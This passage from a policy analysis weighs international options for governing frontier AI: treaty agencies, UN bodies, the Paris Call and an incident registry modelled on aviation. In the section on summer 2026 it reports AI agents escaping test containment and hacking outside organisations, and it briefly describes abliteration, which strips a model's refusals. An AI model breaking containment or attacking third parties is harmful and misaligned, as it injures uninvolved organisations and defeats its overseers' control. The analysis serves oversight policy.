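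Belfield answers the point about detection by noting that although a trained model is a file that someone can copy, training it takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. He also finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. The nuclear-related goods under international export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This answer works for the training of frontier models, but not once someone has released or stolen the weights, because copying a model, unlike diverting uranium, leaves nothing missing.

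His reply to the disagreement about risk is weaker. He argued that governments already shared many concerns and that evaluations would supply the missing evidence. But governments can differ about what to do even when they have the same test results. Institutes have since produced plenty of evidence, and the United States still refused to back the 2026 edition of the scientific report.

Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA itself has failed. He thinks most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Its recent experience in Iran shows that the agency can warn the world when it loses track of nuclear material, but cannot force its way back in to inspect. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, a Turkish report from the agency's general conference in September 2026, quotes its head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors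 and, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months. It could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where the technologies differ. In her view, they can learn even from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for AI, and past proposals can make ambitious ideas respectable again. After the Second World War, for instance, governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation.

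The American version of that proposal, the Baruch Plan, is the most instructive precedent for AI. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the NPT, which became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, an AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

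A Chinese official could easily read Belfield's chip agreement as a new Baruch Plan, which is a serious problem for the proposal. A treaty that starts with the same obligations for everyone would have less of this problem. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore more useful for working out how to get rivals to sign than for working out how to inspect a data centre.

### The case by Robinson and Üzümcü

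Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* on 17 September 2026. They write that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Robinson had already asked for binding rules. After the Seoul summit, she said in a statement for The Elders, the group of former leaders she chaired, that AI safety could not be left to voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries. She wanted inclusive, globally agreed regulations.

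The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is probably a better precedent than the IAEA in one respect. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants to check that companies are not misusing materials that have legitimate uses, much as an AI inspector would have to. The OPCW's record is also impressive. In *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, Arias (2025), then its director-general, reports 193 member states and more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under its verification. Destroying the declared stockpiles took 26 years.

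But OPCW members had agreed to get rid of chemical weapons, so inspectors could watch a stockpile shrink until it was gone. No government proposes to get rid of AI, so an AI inspectorate would have to decide which uses and which models were acceptable, and keep deciding as the technology changed.

The OPCW also cannot punish anyone by itself. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* stresses that the OPCW is not an enforcement agency, although it can investigate at a member's request. Its members must decide how to respond to a violation, and they may disagree. The precedent supports the claim that nearly all countries can accept inspections, including at private companies, but offers less support for the hope that a treaty would stop a powerful country determined to ignore it.

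### Founding the agency with a few countries

International law allows a few Bletchley signatories to conclude a treaty among themselves and invite others to join. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* recommends starting this way, with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies. It argues that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and that an agency could build on the Network's work. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries called for mandatory safety tests and independent oversight in September 2026. Those countries would be natural candidates for such a coalition, though neither the United States nor China was among them.

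A small group could decide faster and test its inspection methods on its own territory. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that such a group may find it harder to attract other countries later. Those countries would have to accept rules they did not write and join an agency whose founders already held the senior posts.

The OPCW's growth from 87 members at its start to 193 is a weaker answer to this objection than it appears. The United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, and China had all taken part in the negotiations, so they were joining an organisation they had helped to design. The founders of an AI treaty could similarly invite the United States and China to help draft it, without making the treaty depend on their ratification. They could also promise to review the voting rules when a large developer's home country joined.

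Until then, the founders could regulate AI on their own territory by licensing data centres, requiring reports of large training runs and testing models from local developers such as France's Mistral. These powers would be useful, and the agency could show sceptics that inspections need not leak trade secrets. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the agency's inspectors would have no right to enter their premises or see their models before release.

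The founders would have more influence over foreign companies that wanted to sell to them. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers abroad that place their models on the European market. If Japan, Britain, Canada and others imposed a common test as well, a company would lose many customers by refusing it. It might still sell elsewhere or release an older model in those countries. And a sales ban would not protect the members from a cyberattack that used a banned model.

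Chips offer another form of pressure. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that dominate the supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and together they could in theory withhold equipment from a country that refused inspections. But they cooperate on export controls partly because they are American allies, and they are very unlikely to use them against the United States.

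A treaty would also offer less protection against a change of government than its legal force suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member leave with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An AI treaty would almost certainly need a similar clause to attract the major powers. One member's departure could be survivable if the remaining members could fund the agency, but if the United States gave notice, the agency could lose access to American models three months later.

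## A new institution under the United Nations

The founders of a treaty agency would have to persuade the United States and China to join. Both already belong to the United Nations, as do the other 26 Bletchley countries, so a body set up by the whole UN membership would formally include them from the start. However, it might not be able to do anything they disliked. The UN has had two AI bodies since 2025, and neither has any power over governments or companies.

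### The Panel and the Dialogue

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes what followed. In 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to more cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each member has one vote, founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through a single resolution, 79/325.

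The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They publish a report every year and can add shorter briefs. The resolution requires both to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and to leave out military uses. The members can therefore tell governments that a type of model is dangerous, but they can't recommend a limit on it. They have no right to see unreleased models, so they depend on what developers and national institutes publish or volunteer.

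Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two scientific exercises that Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep separate now share a leader. The Panel has moved faster than its critics might have expected, publishing a brief on the loss of human control in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel on the subject.

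The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups each year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs publish a non-binding summary.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented a preliminary report there, and Guterres announced several initiatives. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists them: a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills and capacity, a global AI fund and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. Only the pledge has much to do with safety, and none of the four deals with testing frontier models.

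Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Dialogue's work on safety, argue in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They say that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who discuss them have no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue before the next meeting in May 2027, and a common safety baseline compiled from existing texts such as the Seoul company commitments. They say these steps have no downside, which is probably right, but if the UN has yet to connect its own two bodies, it is still some distance from having an inspectorate.

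### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its endorsers make three requests.

They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability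 thresholds.

The wording is weaker than the headlines suggested. The leaders asked companies to make a test mandatory, which only governments can do. A government could also satisfy the request to "explore" an institution by holding a seminar. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text does not create an agency or specify the thresholds.

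Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call at its launch. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries and the Commission. Ten of those countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Bletchley countries that endorsed the Call at launch (10) | Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
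| Other countries that endorsed it (10) | Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, South Africa |
| Bletchley countries that had not endorsed it (18) | Brazil, Chile, China, France, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |

Finland and Norway are not Bletchley signatories, but the absences from the list matter more. It did not include the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers; Britain, which coordinates the Network; or Switzerland, which will host the next summit. No permanent member of the UN Security Council was on it, though half of the Network's ten members were: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission.

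The Call remains open, and support has grown. In November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. (The 26 countries that Perspektif counted in September were probably the same group at an earlier stage.)

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would personally like such a new body within the UN, but he left the form open so that some governments' reservations about the UN would not stop the initiative. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report on the interview, adds that Støre wanted the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 to play a larger part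 because they are more focused forums. Støre and Stubb, who wrote the Call, were therefore not sure that the UN was the best place to negotiate it.

Convening states when an AI system reaches a capability threshold is the least familiar of the three functions. Governments would first have to agree on the threshold and on a test for it, and someone would need a duty to report the result. No such threshold, test or duty exists internationally, and establishing them would be harder than holding the meeting.

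The German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks the approach is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about speed is fair, but his proposal relies on the American government to prosecute its leading AI companies, and it offers nothing to countries such as Kenya that have little power over foreign developers. Governments could also negotiate an institution while enforcing existing law.

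### The Security Council on 23 September

Two days after the launch, France used its month-long presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it a matter of international peace and security and so within the Council's mandate.

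Four outside speakers briefed the ministers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They disagreed about much. Delangue, for instance, warned against fear-based stories about AI and wanted more open-source models, while Bengio spoke of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. But in Xinhua's account, all four asked for better international reporting of AI incidents. Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models. Amodei went furthest towards verification, proposing systems that would let states check one another's commitments. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's report, none of the four asked for a new UN agency.

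Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Chinese ambassador replied from the opposite position. Because both countries have a veto, the Council could not have founded a new institution that afternoon, and Xinhua reports no decision by its members. The meeting was valuable because it put the subject before the only part of the UN that can issue orders to every member state.

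### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, outside the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Gill expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

The summit's best-known result is Guterres's call for member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, reported by the UN's own news service in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, which relies on the news agency AFP, quotes him as asking states to develop the framework within the next year, backed by independent and credible oversight. A year is enough time to start discussions, but finishing a framework by then would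 be ambitious.

The framework would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, rather than an institution. Gill said it was neither a treaty nor a regulation. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, it would bring together safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent checks on advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres favoured national approaches with common terms and comparable assessments over one model for everyone. He did not specify who would carry out the oversight, which is the hardest question and one that the Finnish and Norwegian call at least raised. In September he had urged UN members to explore an institution, so the Bridgetown request was smaller, perhaps because he thought more governments would accept it.

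The hosts also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global south, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' statement named no donors. Gill cited World Bank figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, so a poor country may have no team to respond when an AI agent breaks into its systems.

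Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers of AI to have the right to switch it off as a condition of purchase, and said a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. President Emmanuel Macron of France also saw purchasing power as the way to influence companies. In a video message that dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports, he said developers should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they could enter a market. France had not endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, although the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits that call with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

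The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either Washington or Beijing had committed itself to the Bridgetown appeal.

### How the UN can create a body

Governments that wanted to go beyond a framework could choose between four legal forms. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, covers all four, though the third only indirectly.

| Form | What it requires | What the body could do | Precedent |
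|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body of the General Assembly | A majority of members voting, or two-thirds on important questions such as the budget | Employ UN staff, study, report and coordinate, but not oblige a state to do anything | UN Environment Programme, 1972 |
| Specialised agency | A treaty that enough states ratify, then an agreement with the UN that the Assembly approves | Whatever its treaty allows, with its own members, budget and legal personality | World Health Organization, 1948 |
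| Related organisation | A treaty that enough states ratify, then a looser cooperation agreement with the UN | The same, with more independence from the UN | IAEA, 1957 |
| Subsidiary body of the Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto by a permanent member | Inspect a country against its will, if the Council orders it | Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 |

Bodies created by the UN General Assembly are the quickest to set up because no parliament has to ratify anything. They are also the weakest, since the Assembly can only recommend action to its members. An evaluation office of this kind could publish standards and receive incident reports. It would need the developer's permission to see a model before release, just as the national institutes do.

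The second and third forms both begin with a treaty, so both face the delays of ratification. They differ mainly in the body's relationship with the UN. A specialised agency reports to the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's economic and technical work. The IAEA, a related organisation, reports to the General Assembly each year and can take a breach of its safeguards directly to the Security Council. Stubb spoke of a body like the IAEA within the UN, which would strictly be a related organisation.

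A body can also change its legal form. The Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization by resolution in 1966, and its members turned it into a specialised agency with its own treaty in 1985. An AI office could likewise start small and acquire legal powers later. But the change also made it easier for countries to leave. While the organisation belonged to the Assembly, a country could resign from it only by leaving the UN. The United States left the organisation, but not the UN, at the end of 1996.

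On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a variation on the treaty route, telling the Assembly that the UN should negotiate a Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. He called distrust between countries the main obstacle and wanted to start with comparable test methods and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open negotiations.

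In a framework convention, states agree on general duties and a regular conference of the parties, and leave the precise obligations to later protocols. The climate convention is the best-known example. The Assembly opened talks on it in December 1990, governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994, three years and three months after the talks opened. If the Assembly opened talks on AI in December 2027, the same pace would bring a convention into force in March 2031. The first binding targets for cutting emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in force from 2005.

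### Legitimacy against speed and expertise

The best argument for the UN is that almost every country is a member. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a debate about AI. Most of them have no prospect of joining the Network soon, and Mottley complained that small states often have no say over rules that affect them. A standard that these countries had helped to write would also be harder to dismiss as American, European or Chinese.

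A body created by the Assembly would also be fairly safe from the effects of national elections, because no single government could abolish it, or change its remit as the British and American governments did with their own institutes. It could still run short of money, because the United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member, and an American president who disliked the body could hurt it by paying late.

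The UN's slowness is a more serious weakness. Nearly three years passed between the creation of the advisory body in 2023 and the Panel's preliminary report, and in that time the UN set up only a group of experts and an annual meeting. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are not encouraging either. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, the states involved only extended them until 2028, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

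The Assembly can act faster when the major powers want it to. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. Tony Oweke, who helped to secure the Panel and the Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that members can introduce new resolutions at any time. He was much less hopeful about a stronger role for the UN, because persuading the American government and its allies to trust the organisation would be, he said, "an extremely uphill task".

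The veto is only part of the problem. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and its members outvoted the United States over the Panel in February. But the Panel needed scientists, and other countries have many of them, whereas an evaluation body would need access to the newest American and Chinese models, which an Assembly vote cannot secure.

A new UN institution would also need people who can test the models, and the UN has few, because its expertise is mostly in standards. The ITU group that writes security standards has increased its projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Its membership is also far wider than the Network's, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. But ITU standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them, and a standard for how an agent should identify itself is no test of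 whether the model inside it could help to make a weapon.

These limits suggest a narrower role for the UN. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can nationally and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. On that view, national institutes would keep testing models, while the UN would agree on the thresholds and call the meeting when a model crossed one. The UN would not have to pay for a laboratory, but the institutes' trouble with access would affect its work too.

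### The next twelve months

The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update describes it as an attempt to build political support for the next Dialogue. Members do not adopt resolutions at informal meetings, so the plenary will mainly show which governments are interested.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, but the successor may not share his enthusiasm. Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can block. The United States and China therefore both have a say over who will inherit the request for a framework.

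The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. If governments took the one-year request literally, they would have to finish the framework by late November 2027. The Dialogue is the only meeting of the whole membership on AI governance already planned between the December plenary and that deadline. Oweke expects the Panel and the Dialogue to come up for review in 2027 or 2028. He sees that review as the one point when members could give them "more teeth" for working on norms and principles.

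## A body for evaluation and incident reports only

A framework for all AI risks, like the one Guterres asked for in Bridgetown, gives governments a lot to disagree about. A smaller body could be limited to one or two jobs, such as comparing tests of frontier models and collecting accident reports. Several hundred scientists proposed something close to this in October 2026, and in November a group of governments and AI companies agreed to consider part of it.

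### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Google confirmed Gemini had hacked three companies in a test of its cyber capabilities. Meta disclosed that one of its models had gone online on its own and hacked another company. An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government health portal in June.

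Other cases were less serious. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed OpenAI agents on its sites but found no sign that they had compromised anything, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). A San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity reported that an agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada.

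In each of these cases, a test in one organisation affected another that had not agreed to take part, sometimes in another country. The public learned of several only because the developer chose to disclose them.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI and cybersecurity. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at Canada's institute. By late October, Infobae counted nearly 500 names.

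dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes three recommendations from the signatories. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them much more securely, starting by air-gapping them (cutting them off from outside networks). Governments and experts should help establish an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access, and to "record and track containment failures". Developers should have to report every security incident involving such a failure to this body, which would eventually make the reports public.

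The proposed body would mostly set rules for the test environment and leave the testing of models to others. Air-gapping is safe but inconvenient, because a model without internet access cannot do many of the tasks its developer wants to sell. If companies accepted air-gapping as the default, they would have a good reason to help the body agree on a less strict default. But nothing obliges them to accept it. As Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out, the letter gives the body no legal authority over any laboratory.

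Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. His view weakens the case for alarm more than the case for the registry, since engineers can learn a lot from a record of engineering failures. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

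Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act does require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But it defines a serious incident by the harm done, such as a death or severe disruption to critical infrastructure, so a model's escape that did little damage might not count. It also does not guarantee that Canada or Kenya will hear about an incident reported to the AI Office.

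### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Six states signed at the launch, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds three more whose leaders had taken part.

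| Position on the Paris Call | Who |
|---|---|
| States that signed at launch (6) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| States added on the Dutch list (3) | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Took part but on neither list | United States (through its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent), the UN, the OECD |
| Companies on the Dutch list (9) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

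*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists the Japanese company Sakana AI as a signatory and notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign. Five of the nine states are Bletchley countries, and four belong to the Network. The official list of participants included nobody from the EU, although its AI Office is the only Network member that can fine a developer.

The first of the signatories' three commitments was to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They recognised the role that the Network "can play" in making methods and results more comparable. The mention is welcome after New Delhi, but it does not give the Network a task or any funding.

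They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. The text does not name a host or a date for the repository, or explain who decides which findings are sensitive, a question the Network's members have not settled either.

In the second commitment, which covers the duties of everyone involved in AI, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators little access today could therefore continue to do so and claim to be meeting the commitment.

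Developers made a firmer promise on shutdowns, committing to mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. The summer's incidents happened during tests, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them. Developers also acknowledged the risk of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and is a particular concern with open-weight models.

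Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and developers will share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. They recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) relays a slightly more generous account from Macron's office, in which the participants would study the creation of a specific mechanism, whereas the text leaves open whether they need one.

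CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both points are fair. The text has no deadlines, no penalties and nobody to check on progress. It is also weaker on risk limits than the Seoul commitments, in which each company at least promised to set its own.

On the day of the meeting, Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that France and its partners were creating the start of frontier AI regulation, and that he would press for European rules and urge the Americans and Canadians to do the same (Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026)). The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was more cautious, stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security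 of the AI* (2026). These differences would not prevent a shared registry, as long as the countries described their incidents in the same terms.

### How an incident registry works

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the October letter, compared the proposed body to the study of air accidents, which the whole industry learns from. The comparison is useful because aviation has two reporting systems, one for accidents and one for near misses.

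The American system for reporting near misses in aviation began after TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on 1 December 1974, on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

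The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, they have sent their reports to NASA instead. NASA removes the names and publishes a selection of the reports in a database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

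Aviation accident reports are compulsory. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the other countries concerned, such as the one where the manufacturer is based. It then investigates to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. It should publish the final report within a year if it can.

| | Aviation | The scientists' letter | The Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An accident or serious incident; for voluntary reports, any near miss | A security incident in which containment fails | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm |
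| Who receives it | The other countries concerned; NASA for American near misses | The new international body | Governments and companies, with no central recipient |
| What becomes public | Accident reports, and near misses without names | The incidents, "eventually" | Non-sensitive test findings, with no promise to publish incidents |
| What protects the reporter | No blame in accident reports; penalties waived for honest mistakes | Nothing in the three recommendations | Confidential channels for whistleblowers |

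The scientists' trigger, containment failure, suits AI better than damage does. If developers had to report only damage, they could leave out the failed attempt on the Canadian archives, although the same method might succeed next time. Containment failure is also easier to define than danger, because the developer decides in advance what a model may reach, and a log can show whether it went further. But developers can't report incidents they don't notice, so the registry should also accept reports from victims and outside monitors, who spotted the Wikimedia and Canadian incidents.

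A developer could send its report to its own national institute, which would remove trade secrets and pass the rest to a central office. The office would look for patterns across countries and warn other developers about weaknesses they might share. This would suit the Network, whose members already know the companies. An American developer might also be more willing to confide in an American agency than in an international one. But a national agency could withhold the report, perhaps because its government told it to, as American officials told CAISI to stop publishing. The rules should therefore set a deadline for passing on at least a short summary.

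Publishing too early could help an attacker repeat the incident. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and a registry could follow the same practice. It would send the technical details to affected organisations and other developers at once, and publish them after the repair. The October letter's "eventually" is therefore sensible, but without a deadline companies will postpone publication indefinitely.

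Deciding how to protect the people and companies that report is harder. The scientists want transparency for both "learning and accountability purposes", and these aims can conflict. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's computers may have committed an offence, so its lawyers will probably advise it to say little. If every report can become evidence in a prosecution, the registry will mostly contain incidents that companies could not hide. But guaranteeing immunity to those who report would let careless developers avoid prosecution without becoming more careful.

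Aviation's compromise would work fairly well for AI. A developer that promptly reported an honest mistake could receive a lighter penalty from its regulator. One that hid a failure or kept repeating it would get no leniency, and victims could still sue. This requires a regulator that can impose penalties, which the United States lacks. According to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, no American federal law specifically governs these models. Some governments would have to require reporting before they could reward companies for complying.

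Employees need protection as well. Infobae, citing the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es, reports that OpenAI staff warned managers about dangerous behaviour by its agents weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company did not stop the experiments. If this is right, a confidential channel of the kind promised in Paris might have brought the warning to a government in time.

A registry would also make figures on AI incidents easier to interpret. In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported more attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, this increase was in reports to the National Cyber Security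 Centre, and Burnham gave no breakdown. More reports can mean more attacks or more willingness to report them. A registry would have the same problem in its first years, when a rising count might even show that it was succeeding in getting incidents reported. Common definitions, and a record of how many tests each developer ran, would help to distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting.

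An incident registry would cost little compared with an inspectorate and would not need access to a model's weights, so it is the part of this route least exposed to disputes like the one over British access. The evaluation half is more exposed, because a public repository can only contain results from models that somebody was allowed to test.

### From the G7 to the G20

The G7 and the G20 have no permanent staff, but their members can create a body that has its own. AI executives met political leaders at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, and Macron presented his November meeting as a continuation of those talks. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models. Ministers have discussed the idea but not adopted it.

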